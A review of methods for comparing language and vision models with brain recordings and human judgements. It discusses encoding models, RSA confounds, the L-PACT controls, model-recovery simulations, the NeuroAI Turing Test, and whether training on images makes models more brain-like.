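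The study also tested whether the layers of a model correspond to stages of processing in the brain. Several earlier studies had found that deeper layers best match regions further from the senses, such as those that combine information over a whole story. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. In most pairs of layers, both layers predicted most of the 416 brain regions about equally well, and the regions that early or late layers predicted better differed between languages. The vectors changed considerably from layer to layer, so the information that predicts brain activity must largely survive these changes. GPT-2 gave a similar result. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences between layers in some regions, but again no simple progression.

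BERT and FastText differ in their training data, vocabulary and number of dimensions as well as in their use of context, so comparing them doesn't show that context is irrelevant. A fairer comparison is between BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on context, and its final layer. In English, the final layer explained variance beyond the input vectors in 46 regions, while the input vectors explained none beyond the final layer. Yang and colleagues also gave BERT only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. Listeners could remember the rest of the story, so this design may underestimate how much context matters.

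The scores were also very low. The default mode network, one of the best-predicted groups of regions, reached an average correlation of only 0.038. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which responds to sound. In the regression, both models' vectors are timed to when the narrator says each word, so both contain information about the rate of speech. A baseline that uses only word rate would show how much of the match could be due to meaning.

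### Features that coincide in the stimuli

Two systems can also get a high RSA score without using any of the same features. Suppose people judge objects only by whether they are alive, and a model judges them only by whether they are round. In a large set of photographs, half the objects are alive and half are round. Let m be the share of objects that are either both alive and round or neither alive nor round.

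Write aᵢ = 1 if object i is alive and −1 if not, and bᵢ = 1 if it is round and −1 if not. The distance between two objects is 0 if they have the same value and 1 if they differ, so the human distance is (1 − aᵢaⱼ)/2 and the model distance is (1 − bᵢbⱼ)/2. In a large set, aᵢaⱼ and bᵢbⱼ both average about zero over all pairs, and the correlation between the distances is the average of (aᵢbᵢ)(aⱼbⱼ). For a single object, aᵢbᵢ is 1 when the properties agree and −1 when they don't, so it averages m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1. Therefore

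RSA = (2m − 1)².

The score is 1 if the properties agree for every object, 0.64 if they agree for 90% of objects, 0.25 for 75%, and 0 for 50%. Agreement for 87% of objects would give 0.55, the correlation Mahner and colleagues found between people and an image network, so a score of that size doesn't require any shared features.

The best solution is to choose photographs in which the properties come apart, such as starfish and footballs. If the photographs already exist, the researcher can measure the rival property and calculate a partial correlation, which removes its linear contribution:

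r(H, M without B) = (r_HM − r_HB r_MB) / √[(1 − r_HB²)(1 − r_MB²)].

Here H, M and B are the lists of distances for people, the model and the baseline property. If people and the model correlate at 0.5, but the baseline correlates with people at 0.6 and with the model at 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.14.

This correction works only for properties that someone has thought of and measured accurately, and it can't separate properties that always occur together. The same problem arises with stories as with photographs. If all the frightening stories in an experiment take place at night, a model that represents only the time of day will seem to represent fear.

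### Applying many controls at once

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combines many such checks in a procedure called L-PACT. A model must pass all four of its tests, or gates, to count as aligned with the brain. The table compares each gate with a looser rule that ignores some or all of the controls.

| Gate | What a model's vectors must do | Successes under a looser rule | Passes |
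|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict new brain activity better than basic features and better than every severe control | 196 of 414 beat the basic features | 0 |
| Relations | Reproduce the pattern of relations among brain regions better than every control | 1,224 of 2,304 show some resemblance | 0 |
| Mechanism | Predict matching brain responses selectively worse after losing one component, such as how surprising each word is | 2,710 of 4,320 predict worse | 0 |
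| Reliability | Reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings, and still beat the controls | 809 of 2,304 reach a quarter of it before controls | 0 |

The severe controls include random vectors of the same size, random vectors that change as slowly over time as the real ones, and the model's own vectors shifted in time so that they accompany the wrong words. Other controls shuffle the story's words or blocks, reverse the context, restart the model at each sentence, or swap the layer labels. Jia applied the procedure to six language models and three datasets of people hearing natural speech. Jia attributes the apparent match to the controls in all 146 final comparisons.

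This negative result is not decisive, because the models barely predicted brain activity in the first place, which left hardly any match for the controls to explain. Only 35 of the 138 raw correlations were positive. In the analysis of mechanisms, the average score before removing anything was 0.02 in one dataset and about zero or slightly negative in the other two. In the MEG dataset, removing a component lowered the average score from about 0 to −0.10. L-PACT's looser rule counts this drop as a success, even though a model that predicts nothing has no useful component to lose.

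The prediction gate is also very strict because it compares the model with the best of up to eight controls, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be high by luck. If eight controls have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the best one will score about 1.4 standard deviations above that true score on average, so a model with a small real advantage will usually lose. When Jia compared the models with the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of the 414 predictions and 435 of the 2,304 relational comparisons passed, but still no model passed all four gates.

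Some controls also keep much of the information that a real correspondence would involve. Vectors from the wrong layer still contain word meaning, and Yang and colleagues found that most layers predict the brain about equally well. If a layer fails to beat this control, that counts against a claim about that particular layer, but not against the claim that the model represents what words mean. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can capture real language-related structure.

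The independent evidence is also limited. After all the eligibility checks, each dataset's average result for the models comes from a single independent unit, so the reported confidence intervals have no width. One dataset supplies 134 of the 146 comparisons. The largest model has fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. Jia did show that L-PACT can give a positive result, by planting an artificial signal that passed all four gates. But the planted signal predicted the simulated brain activity almost perfectly (a score of 0.99), so the test does little to show whether L-PACT would detect a weak correspondence.

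L-PACT therefore doesn't refute published encoding models that predict new brain data well. It is still unknown whether their scores would hold up under the same controls, and finding out requires running the controls on those models and datasets.

### Evidence that the match is more than an artefact

Parra tested whether any network with a similar design would match the brain. He gave the sentences from his fMRI comparison to three models trained on protein sequences instead of text. These models had learned to fill in missing items, as had the bidirectional language models in the study. They scored at most 0.03, while the lowest score among the language models was 0.23. These scores are correlations divided by an estimated noise ceiling of 0.32, so 0.23 corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.07.

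Comparisons with very many measurements can produce spurious matches, so Parra also compressed each brain recording from about 200,000 values to 50, keeping 75 to 80% of the variance. The intact language models' scores did not change reliably.

The protein comparison is good evidence that the models need to learn from language to get these scores, but it doesn't rule out all the simpler explanations. The sentences come from the passage data that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. Parra used five splits of 80% training and 20% test data, and doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage were kept together. If they weren't, a language model could benefit from the leak because it gives similar vectors to sentences on the same topic. A model trained on proteins might not do this, and would then score poorly despite the leak.

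Two of Parra's other results also call for caution. The language models generally matched the brain best in their late layers. Hadidi and colleagues found the same pattern with shuffled splits but not with contiguous ones, although the two studies used different brain regions and mostly different models. Parra also concludes that unidirectional models match the brain better than bidirectional ones. However, he averaged over all tokens for the unidirectional models and used a single special token for the bidirectional ones, and such choices alone can create a difference.

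Much of the field already avoids these errors, which is the strongest reply to the criticism. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies of language and the brain that used other datasets. Many of them also controlled for word rate or other simple features, though few considered position. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, had attributed the interesting connections in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published version adds that many studies avoid these pitfalls and that the paper is not a "blanket critique of the field".

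In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) had asked for this kind of precision when reviewing the preprint. He agrees that shuffled splits are a serious mistake, but points out that the three datasets are small and unusual. Hadidi and colleagues also studied only brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Such regions may respond strongly to every sentence, while an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. They reply that activity in these regions varies reliably from sentence to sentence, but accept that simple baselines might do less well elsewhere.

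Larger studies also support some of the conclusions that failed in the reanalysis. Nastase cites work using fMRI on about 100 people and MEG on 95 that found a relationship between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues describe the evidence outside their three datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

Contiguous splits are the minimum for such studies. Nastase recommends considering harder tests, in which the regression predicts responses to a new story, to words that never occurred in the training data, or in people whose recordings it wasn't fitted to. Success on new words can't come from memorising a response to each word, and success on a new story can't come from relying on neighbouring moments. The regression could still be relying on word rate or position, which vary in every story, so even these tests need the simple baselines.

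## Checking the test on cases with known answers

Even if a model beats every simple baseline and gets the highest score, it may not be the one most like people, because the comparison method may be biased towards the wrong model. Human data alone can't reveal this error, since nobody knows which model should score highest. Researchers therefore test the method on cases where they know the answer. In model recovery, they generate data from a known model and check whether that model gets the highest score. They can also use another person's brain data in place of the model's to find out what score a real human brain would get.

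### A known network in place of the brain

Han and colleagues found that very different image networks predict macaque brain recordings almost equally well. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the method couldn't distinguish between them. To find out which, the researchers replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew.

The researchers compared six network designs. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across an image. CORnet-S is recurrent, so signals pass through some of its layers repeatedly. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information between patches of the image without using attention. The researchers recorded how 3,000 units in each layer of a target network responded to 3,200 images of synthetic objects, and tested how well each of the six designs could match these responses. The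 network with the same design as the target usually came from a separate training run, so it wasn't an exact copy.

These conditions were much easier than those of any brain experiment, because the responses contained no noise and the right design was always among the candidates. Linear regression still gave the highest score to a wrong design for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases, the best match for ResNet18 was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks. A neuroscientist who got the same result for a brain area would conclude that the area relies on recurrent connections. CKA gave the highest score to the right design for every target tested, but some wrong designs scored almost as high.

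In practice, no candidate will have exactly the same design as the brain, so Han and colleagues also removed the target's own design from the candidates. They then tested whether the scores favoured the target's family, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. The two families' scores overlapped heavily. With CKA, they did not differ significantly in seven layers of the convolutional target ResNet34 and seven layers of the transformer target ViT-L/16. With regression, they did not differ significantly in six layers of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. CKA was therefore less successful at recognising the target's family than at finding an exact match.

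Photographs and synthetic objects separated the designs better than textures and noise did. This was true even in early layers, although researchers often use textures to study the corresponding parts of the brain. However, there were only 135 images of textures and noise and at least 3,000 of every other kind, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

AlexNet also predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Since sharing a design did not clearly raise the score, this method leaves little room for a better model of the brain to score higher than AlexNet.

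### Synthetic human choices

People's answers vary, so the right model is too easy to find in a simulation without noise. Avitan and Golan therefore simulated the odd-one-out task with as much variability as real people show. They first fitted 20 image models to 4.5 million human choices from the THINGS data.

Let X be a table with one row for each of the 1,854 photographs and one column for each of the p units in a model's final layer. The fit multiplies X by a table of weights W, with p rows and p columns, and computes the similarities between photographs as

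S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ.

The choice probabilities follow the formula that Zheng and colleagues used for the odd-one-out task, with exp(Sᵢⱼ/T) in place of exp(Sᵢⱼ). A higher temperature, T, makes the choices more random. If the three similarities are 3, 1 and 0, as for the beetle, bison and abacus, the most likely choice has a probability of 84% at T = 1 but only 63% at T = 2. Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each model until its most likely choice had an average probability of 67.8%, the human noise ceiling. With this adjustment, even a model that predicted people's choices badly would answer as consistently as people do.

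To find W, they minimised

−(1/N) Σ log P(observed choice) + λ‖W − γI‖²,

where N is the number of choices and I is the identity matrix. The first term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The second penalises any W that does more than rescale the whole space by a single factor γ, so the distances change shape only where the choices justify it. The fit is very flexible all the same. A model with 1,024 units has more than a million weights, and VGG19, with 4,096 units, has almost 17 million.

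Avitan and Golan then used each of the 20 fitted models in turn as the simulated human. This source model generated answers to new trios of photographs. They reset all 20 models, including the source, to their original vectors and fitted new weights to these answers. Each model then predicted the source's answers about photographs that had not been used to fit any of them. Recovery succeeded if the source's predictions were the most accurate. Avitan and Golan ran 600 such tests, 30 for each source, at each of 18 dataset sizes.

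| Contest | Training trios | Correct winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models | Thousands | Below 20% |
| 20 models | 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 20 models | 4.2 million | Below 80% |
| 30 models | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| 30 models, where only the training objective has to be right | 4.2 million | 73.7% |
| 30 models, where only the type of architecture has to be right | 4.2 million | 70.3% |

Random guessing among 20 models would succeed 5% of the time, so the choices do contain information about which model made them. But 4.2 million trios is nearly the size of the THINGS dataset, and few laboratories will collect more. Avitan and Golan regard 100,000 trials as typical of smaller experiments, and at that size the test picked a wrong model more often than the right one.

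The result for training objectives is more worrying, because researchers often use such comparisons to ask what kind of training makes a model more humanlike. The models here were trained on labels, on images alone, or on images with captions. Picking one of the 30 models at random would give the right kind of training 36% of the time. Even with millions of trios, the winner had the wrong kind in about a quarter of the contests.

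### Why the wrong model wins

The errors were systematic. The version of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder repeatedly ranked first at predicting answers that another model had generated. Removing it wouldn't solve the problem, because four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average when predicting their own answers.

The same CLIP model also had the highest score on the real human choices. It predicted 59.6% of them, just ahead of the image classifier ViT-L/16 at 59.3%, and no single model did significantly better than the rest. The simulations make this narrow win even less informative. Suppose each of 20 models is equally likely to be the source, and that one of them always wins on its own answers but also wins 5% of the time on each of the others'. When it wins, the probability that it is the source is

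1 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) = 51%.

CLIP may still resemble people, even though it tends to win when it shouldn't. Without any fitting, it came second on the human choices with 47.8%. ViT-L/16 was well ahead with 53.7%, but fitting removed that lead.

Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to its 500 main dimensions, which gave all the models the same number of weights to adjust. The errors therefore don't seem to arise because models with more units have more weights. They also measured how much fitting a model to human choices changes its distances between photographs, using one minus a correlation between the distances before and after fitting. The change was smallest for CLIP, at 0.17, and largest for Inception-ResNet-v2, at 0.62. Fitting made all the models more like the human choices and so more like one another.

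A regression on all pairs of models linked the errors to these shifts. Models whose distances changed little tended to be better at predicting other models' answers, while those whose distances changed a lot were harder to recover as the source. A plausible explanation is that every simulated human answers from a space already fitted to human judgements. CLIP starts close to such a space, so it can reach the right similarities with small changes to its weights. A model like Inception-ResNet-v2 needs large changes, which the penalty discourages, even when the answers come from its own fitted space.

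The other factor was the number of dimensions that carry much of the variation in the fitted space. Avitan and Golan estimated it as

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along dimension i. Two dimensions with equal variance count as 2, while variances of 3 and 1 count as 1.6. CLIP had the lowest value after fitting, 16, and EfficientNet B7 the highest, 218. Models with high values were harder to recover, perhaps because they had more to relearn from noisy choices. This finding is less secure than the one about shifts. When Avitan and Golan used another estimate of dimensionality, its effect was no longer significant, but the effect of the shifts remained. Both results are also correlations among only 20 models.

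### Accuracy against identifiability

Restricting the weights makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. Averaged over the 20 models, accuracy on human choices is 43% with the original vectors, 49% with one adjustable weight per unit, and 55% with the full table of weights. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations at different levels of flexibility, recovery fell as flexibility rose. A researcher who chose a method by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one worst at identifying the source.

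The original vectors aren't always the better choice. In the simulations without fitting, the simulated human used the source model's vectors unchanged, so the source model's predictions were already right. Real people might weight the same features differently, which is a common reason for fitting. Fitting is therefore appropriate for testing whether a model contains the information people use, but a small lead over other models after fitting is weak evidence of which model is most like people.

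Better stimuli could reduce the trade-off. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing trios on which the models disagree, since most random trios probably do little to distinguish them. They also suggest constraining the fit, for example by requiring non-negative values so that features can't cancel one another out. Researchers can test any such change in the same simulation before recruiting participants.

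The exact percentages depend on the set of models, and these simulations cover only one behavioural task. Brain recordings consist of many continuous measurements with noise that is hard to simulate, so recovery from them could be better or worse. Avitan and Golan cite one encouraging case, in which RSA without fitting identified which brain area a set of realistic, subsampled recordings came from. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression with RSA on simulated responses, including simulated fMRI data, and finds that neither method is best in every case. Each simulation compares the model that generated the responses with another model that has the same number of features.

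These simulations have a more basic limit, which is that the true source of the data is always one of the candidates. In a real comparison the data come from people, and no candidate model is a human mind. A test therefore needs to identify the source correctly in simulations, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the model that wins a real comparison is like a person. If the test often picks the wrong source, that is still a good reason to distrust a narrow win.

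### Another brain in place of the model

A score for a model is hard to interpret until we know what another human brain would score on the same test. Feather and colleagues base a standard they call the NeuroAI Turing Test on this comparison between brains. Alan Turing's original test was whether people could tell a machine from a person by its behaviour. The NeuroAI version also requires the model's internal activity to match a brain's at least as closely as one brain's activity matches another's.

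Let Xᵢ be the responses of person or animal i to some stimuli, Xₘ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and d a measure of distance between two sets of responses. The test compares two sets of distances:

Δ_brains = {d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), for every pair i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {d(Xₘ, Xᵢ), for every i}.

The researcher chooses a statistical test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, such as a rank test, and a threshold α, such as 0.05. The model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly (p ≥ α) and the model's distances aren't systematically larger, judged by a statistic such as the difference in means. The researcher can use any measure of distance, and each one gives a different test.

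The scores also need a correction for noise. When we compare two brains, both sets of responses contain noise, but when we compare a model with a brain, only the brain's do. Suppose the true similarity is 0.6 in both cases, and repeated recordings of the same brain correlate at 0.5. The measured similarity would be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 between two brains and 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42 between the model and a brain, so the model would seem closer to a brain than another brain is. Feather and colleagues therefore divide each score by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, with the model's equal to 1, which brings both scores back to 0.6. The correction is approximate and works best when the recordings are reliable.

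By this standard, models have little room left to improve on several benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the between-animal score for macaque inferior temporal cortex, nearly 90% for mouse visual cortex, and a similar figure for human fMRI responses to natural images. Models also come close for the entorhinal cortex of rodents, an area involved in navigation. Models are far behind in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, and gaps remain for human hearing, language and physical understanding. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

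Most of the nearly saturated benchmarks measure responses to images, and the macaque benchmark covers only the first 200 milliseconds of the response. A score of 90% there is good evidence about early object vision but little evidence about states such as fear or belief. The score is also relative to how well one brain's measurements predict another's, so if two brains predict each other poorly, a model that scores 90% still predicts poorly.

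### When no difference was found

A study with too little data can miss a real difference, which can make the first condition of the NeuroAI Turing Test impossible to fail. Suppose a study uses RSA to compare three monkeys and a model. This gives three distances between monkeys and three between the model and a monkey. In the worst result for the model, all three of its distances are larger than the three between monkeys. Of the 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, two are this extreme, one in each direction, so a two-sided rank test gives p = 0.10. Even this model therefore meets the condition at a threshold of 0.05.

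The second condition could catch such a model, but Feather and colleagues don't say how large a difference must be to count as systematic. If any excess counted, a model exactly as close to the monkeys as they are to one another would fail about half the time by chance. If only a significant excess counted, the second condition would add little to the first.

An equivalence test would solve this. The researcher states the largest acceptable gap in advance and passes the model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. A small study has a wide interval, so it would usually pass no model rather than every model. Avitan and Golan used an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.05, to show that human choices were predicted as well with their penalty on the weights as with a more common one.

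The distances also aren't independent. Ten people form 45 pairs, and one person with an unusual brain or a poor recording affects nine of them. A test that treats all 45 distances as separate observations therefore exaggerates the evidence. *Only Brains Align with Brains* samples 50 combinations of predictor and target from ten people but, more cautiously, calculates the uncertainty from the number of people.

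Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too lenient when data are limited, but they attribute this to the dataset rather than the test. They advise researchers to measure how the between-animal score changes as they add neurons, stimuli or repetitions. In mouse visual cortex, for example, using more images raised the score. If the score is still rising, the baseline is too low and a pass means little. The advice is sensible, but it makes any pass provisional until someone shows that the baseline has levelled off.

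### Why one brain is a low bar

Some models predict a group's average brain response better than one person's recordings do. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses. Its developers tested it on four studies of new people without retraining it. In all four, it predicted the group's average response better than most participants' recordings did. In the study with the clearest signal, its correlation with the average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the median participant.

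This result says more about single recordings than about the model's likeness to a brain. Each recording contains noise as well as peculiarities of the person, and a model that captures what people have in common can avoid both. If any two people's data correlate at r, then one person's data correlate with the average of n others at

r √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r]).

Simkova and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.16 between individuals' arrangements of everyday scenes. At that level of agreement, the average of 62 other people's arrangements would correlate with each person's at 0.38. A model that reproduced this average exactly would correlate with a person more than twice as strongly as another person does, without representing anything that makes individuals different. The claim that a model predicts readers' judgements as well as one reader predicts another is therefore weaker than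 it sounds.

Researchers can make the baseline stricter by averaging several people's recordings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports both versions for 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. The lower baseline uses one person's recordings to predict another's, and the higher one uses the average of nine people's recordings to predict the tenth's. With linear regression, the best models reached or exceeded the lower baseline in almost all of 19 visual regions. With RSA, the highest-scoring model reached between 30% and 86% of that baseline, depending on the region. Whether models appear to match brains or fall far behind can therefore depend on the method, even with the same recordings. The models' apparent success with regression is probably due in part to noise in the predicting person's recordings, which the models don't have.

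A single score also doesn't show which parts of a brain response a model predicts. Two models might both explain half the variation in a brain region's responses, one by capturing what an object is and the other by capturing where it is. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes comparing which dimensions of a person's brain response can be recovered from a model and which can be recovered from other people's brains. Another brain then sets a benchmark for which dimensions a model should recover, as well as for its overall score.

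### Relations between regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* introduces alignment pattern analysis, a method that uses the characteristic relations between brain regions. One person's primary visual cortex (V1), for example, should match another person's V1 well, neighbouring visual areas somewhat less, and distant areas less still. If a layer of a model corresponds to V1, it should show the same pattern.

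For a region r in one person, the pattern lists how well that region matches each of the N regions in another person:

α_r = [s(r, 1), s(r, 2), …, s(r, N)],

where s is any similarity score, divided here by the lower brain-to-brain baseline. For a model, a layer takes the place of region r. The correlation between the two lists shows how similar the patterns are.

Suppose we compare two models with V1, using four regions and invented scores.

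| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face region | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.22 |

Both models score 0.5 for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But model B matches the face region just as well, which suggests that it contains a broad mixture of visual features rather than a representation specific to V1. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so a model that matched every region very weakly could still have the right pattern. A model therefore needs both a good score for the region and a good match to the pattern.

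The human patterns were reliable. They were similar from person to person and differed between regions. They also resembled the brain's wiring, as estimated from scans of 1,065 other people, but this resemblance was above chance in only six of the 19 regions.

The models did much worse, and none matched the human patterns as well as people matched one another. The models with the best scores for a region often didn't have the patterns closest to the human ones. The clearest example was V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained to predict hidden parts of a clip. These models had the highest overall scores on both RSA and regression, but their patterns matched poorly in most regions. With regression, they predicted V1 and higher visual areas about equally well, whereas a good model of V1 should do worse on the higher areas, which respond to more complex features.

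The study considered a model plausible for a region if it tied with the leading model, meaning that its average score fell within the leader's 95% confidence interval. Many regions had several tied models. Requiring a tie on the pattern as well removed most of them, including V-JEPA 2 in most regions. Here too, a tie means only that the data don't separate two models. The leader is only the best of the available models, so the remaining models did well compared with other models but still fell short of a human brain.

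Some of the gap between models and brains could come from something other than how they represent the videos. People watching the same clip may move their eyes in similar ways or become more alert at the same moments, which could link brain regions across people. The models had no eye movements, and the analysis averaged their vectors over each three-second clip. A baseline built from brains includes everything that brains share, so a model's failure to reach it doesn't show which shared property the model lacks.

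*Only Brains Align with Brains* acknowledges that a high prediction score may be enough for a practical tool, such as a simulation of how a brain region will respond to new videos. The claim that a model works like that region needs a stricter test, which is whether the patterns match too. None of the 47 models matched the RSA patterns as closely as another person's brain did.

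## Comparing language models with CLIP-style encoders

People learn what a dog is partly by seeing dogs, so many researchers expect a model trained on pictures and text to match people better than one trained only on text. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether it does. Some of the conflict reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from comparisons in which one model had more information than the other, or researchers examined one model's vectors and another model's answers.

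### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a language model gets the word "apple", while a CLIP-style encoder and human participants get a photograph of a red apple. If the participants pair the apple with a fire engine because both are red, only the encoder has the information to predict this. Its better score would reflect the colour in the photograph and wouldn't show that training on pictures had given it more humanlike concepts. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both models the same text and using only the encoder's text half.

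The models' training should also match. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, while Google trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on books and Wikipedia. If CLIP scores lower than BERT, the cause could be the pictures, the style of the captions or the size of the network. The cleanest design is to take two copies of one language model and train one of them further on captioned pictures. A third copy should learn from the captions alone, because this new text could change the vectors by itself.

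Researchers also have to choose a layer, and models with more layers have more chances of a high score. The language model Llama 3 has 33 sets of vectors, while GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, has one. Researchers can remove this advantage by using one set of words to choose the layer and another to score it. Models with more coordinates have a similar advantage when researchers fit a linear map, because the map has more weights to adjust, but RSA without fitting avoids this.

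### Why images and texts sit apart in CLIP's space

In CLIP's latent space, images occupy one region and texts another. This may seem to contradict the training objective, which gives matching images and captions nearby vectors. But the objective only requires a caption to be nearer to its image than other captions are. For an image vector fᵢ and text vectors gⱼ, all of length 1, training minimises

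−log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ/T)],

plus the same expression with images and texts swapped. T is a positive number that training also adjusts.

Now take any set of image vectors uᵢ and text vectors vⱼ of length 1, and give them an extra coordinate that pushes them apart:

fᵢ = (√(1 − a²) uᵢ, a) and gⱼ = (√(1 − a²) vⱼ, −a).

The new vectors still have length 1, and their dot products are

fᵢ·gⱼ = (1 − a²) uᵢ·vⱼ − a².

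The term −a² is the same for every pair, so it cancels out of the fraction, and a smaller T compensates for the factor 1 − a². The gap therefore doesn't change the loss. CLIP's image and text encoders start from separate random weights, and an untrained network tends to give all its inputs similar vectors, so images and texts begin in different regions. The objective does little to bring those regions together.

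The gap can make comparisons between images and text misleading. With a = 0.6, a photograph of a dog and a perfectly matched caption have a cosine similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Two photographs of unrelated things, with uᵢ·uⱼ = 0, have a similarity of 0.36. The photograph of the dog is then closer to a photograph of a truck than to the words "a dog". If people sorted photographs and captions together by meaning, CLIP's similarities would appear not to match their groupings.

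The gap between image and text vectors doesn't change an RSA score when all the inputs are of one kind. For two images, the cosine distance is 1 − fᵢ·fⱼ = (1 − a²)(1 − uᵢ·uⱼ), so the gap shrinks all the distances by the same factor. For mixed inputs, researchers can remove a gap of this simple kind by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector.

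### Does training on pictures help with words?

Bavaresco and Fernández came close to the ideal design by comparing two models built from BERT. SimCSE is BERT trained further on a million sentences from Wikipedia, without pictures. MCSE had the same training plus a CLIP-like task with 83,000 photographs and their captions. Bavaresco and Fernández put each of 320 nouns into five neutral sentences, such as "Someone mentioned the …", and averaged the noun's vectors. They then used RSA to compare the models with people's ratings of the nouns on 48 experiential attributes and with fMRI responses from 36 people.

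| Model | Trained with | Match to ratings | Match to fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | Text | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | Text and pictures | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VisualBERT | Text and pictures | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CLIP, text half | Text and pictures | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | Text | 0.45 | 0.14 |

MCSE scored below SimCSE on both measures. VisualBERT, a version of BERT trained further on captioned pictures and questions about pictures, scored far below BERT. CLIP isn't a matched comparison, but its text encoder did no better on the brain data than GloVe, which ignores context. CLAP, which learned from sounds and their descriptions, scored close to zero on both measures.

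The pictures also don't seem to have added anything detectable in these brain data. When Bavaresco and Fernández removed the part of MCSE's distances that SimCSE's distances could predict, MCSE's correlation with the brain data fell to 0.00. The same happened to VisualBERT when they removed BERT's contribution.

The models were also tested on sentences that resembled captions, such as "There is a … on a table in a restaurant", in case neutral sentences had put the picture-trained models at a disadvantage. The caption-like sentences raised every model's score but didn't change the order. The kind of noun mattered more. The order stayed the same for nouns that named events, but the differences among the models were no longer significant for nouns that named objects, although SimCSE still beat MCSE when the test covered only the matched pairs. The disadvantage of training on pictures therefore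 came mainly from words for events, which are harder to photograph than objects.

A later study from the same group, *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared ten models with fMRI data from 16 people who had seen 180 words, each in six sentences in one condition and with six pictures in the other. The models included CLIP and ALIGN, a similar encoder from Google. VisualBERT and LXMERT mix words and parts of pictures inside one network, while IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT attach an image encoder to a large language model. The remaining models (BERT, Mistral, Llama 3 and GloVe) learned only from text.

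For the sentences, VisualBERT had the highest correlation in the brain's language network (0.10) and tied for the highest in the visual network (0.09). It scored significantly higher than BERT in both. For the pictures, all six vision-language models scored higher than their text-only counterparts, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual network. Removing BERT's contribution did not significantly lower VisualBERT's scores on the sentences, whereas it had eliminated the match in the earlier study.

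| | Bavaresco and Fernández | Bavaresco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 320 nouns, half of them events | 180 words, of which 128 are nouns |
| What people saw | One noun at a time | Words in sentences or with pictures |
| What people did | Rated how often they encounter the thing | Thought about the word's meaning |
| Brain areas | Areas associated with meaning | Language network and visual network |
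| Input to the models | Five generic sentences | The sentences or pictures that people saw |
| Layers | Average of the best three | Best one |

Bavaresco and colleagues favour the explanation that people need context to recall what they know from sight. Someone who sees the word "bird" alone might judge its frequency without picturing a bird, so a model that has learned what birds look like would have no advantage. This is plausible, and the caption-like sentences don't refute it, because they changed the context for the models but not for the people in the scanner.

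However, VisualBERT's best layer for the sentences was its first, which counts against this explanation because the rest of the sentence has had little influence on a word's vector at that point. If context matters, it probably matters more for the people than for the model. The choice of words or brain areas could also explain the reversal. To find out, researchers could scan the same people reading the same words with and without context, and analyse the same brain areas each time.

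Even if VisualBERT clearly did better, that wouldn't show that pictures were the reason, because VisualBERT also learned from captions and neither study includes a copy of BERT trained on those captions alone.

The reversal also doesn't extend to CLIP-style encoders. On the sentences, ALIGN never significantly beat BERT, and in the visual network the text-only model Mistral beat both CLIP and ALIGN. CLIP and ALIGN scored well with pictures, above 0.3 in the language network, but the text-only models hadn't received the pictures. When Bavaresco and colleagues gave every model only the word, CLIP and ALIGN scored much lower, and ALIGN scored below BERT in both networks. The scores of LXMERT and IDEFICS2 fell only slightly, and LXMERT scored highest. Both studies therefore suggest that CLIP-style encoders have no advantage over language models when neither gets a picture.

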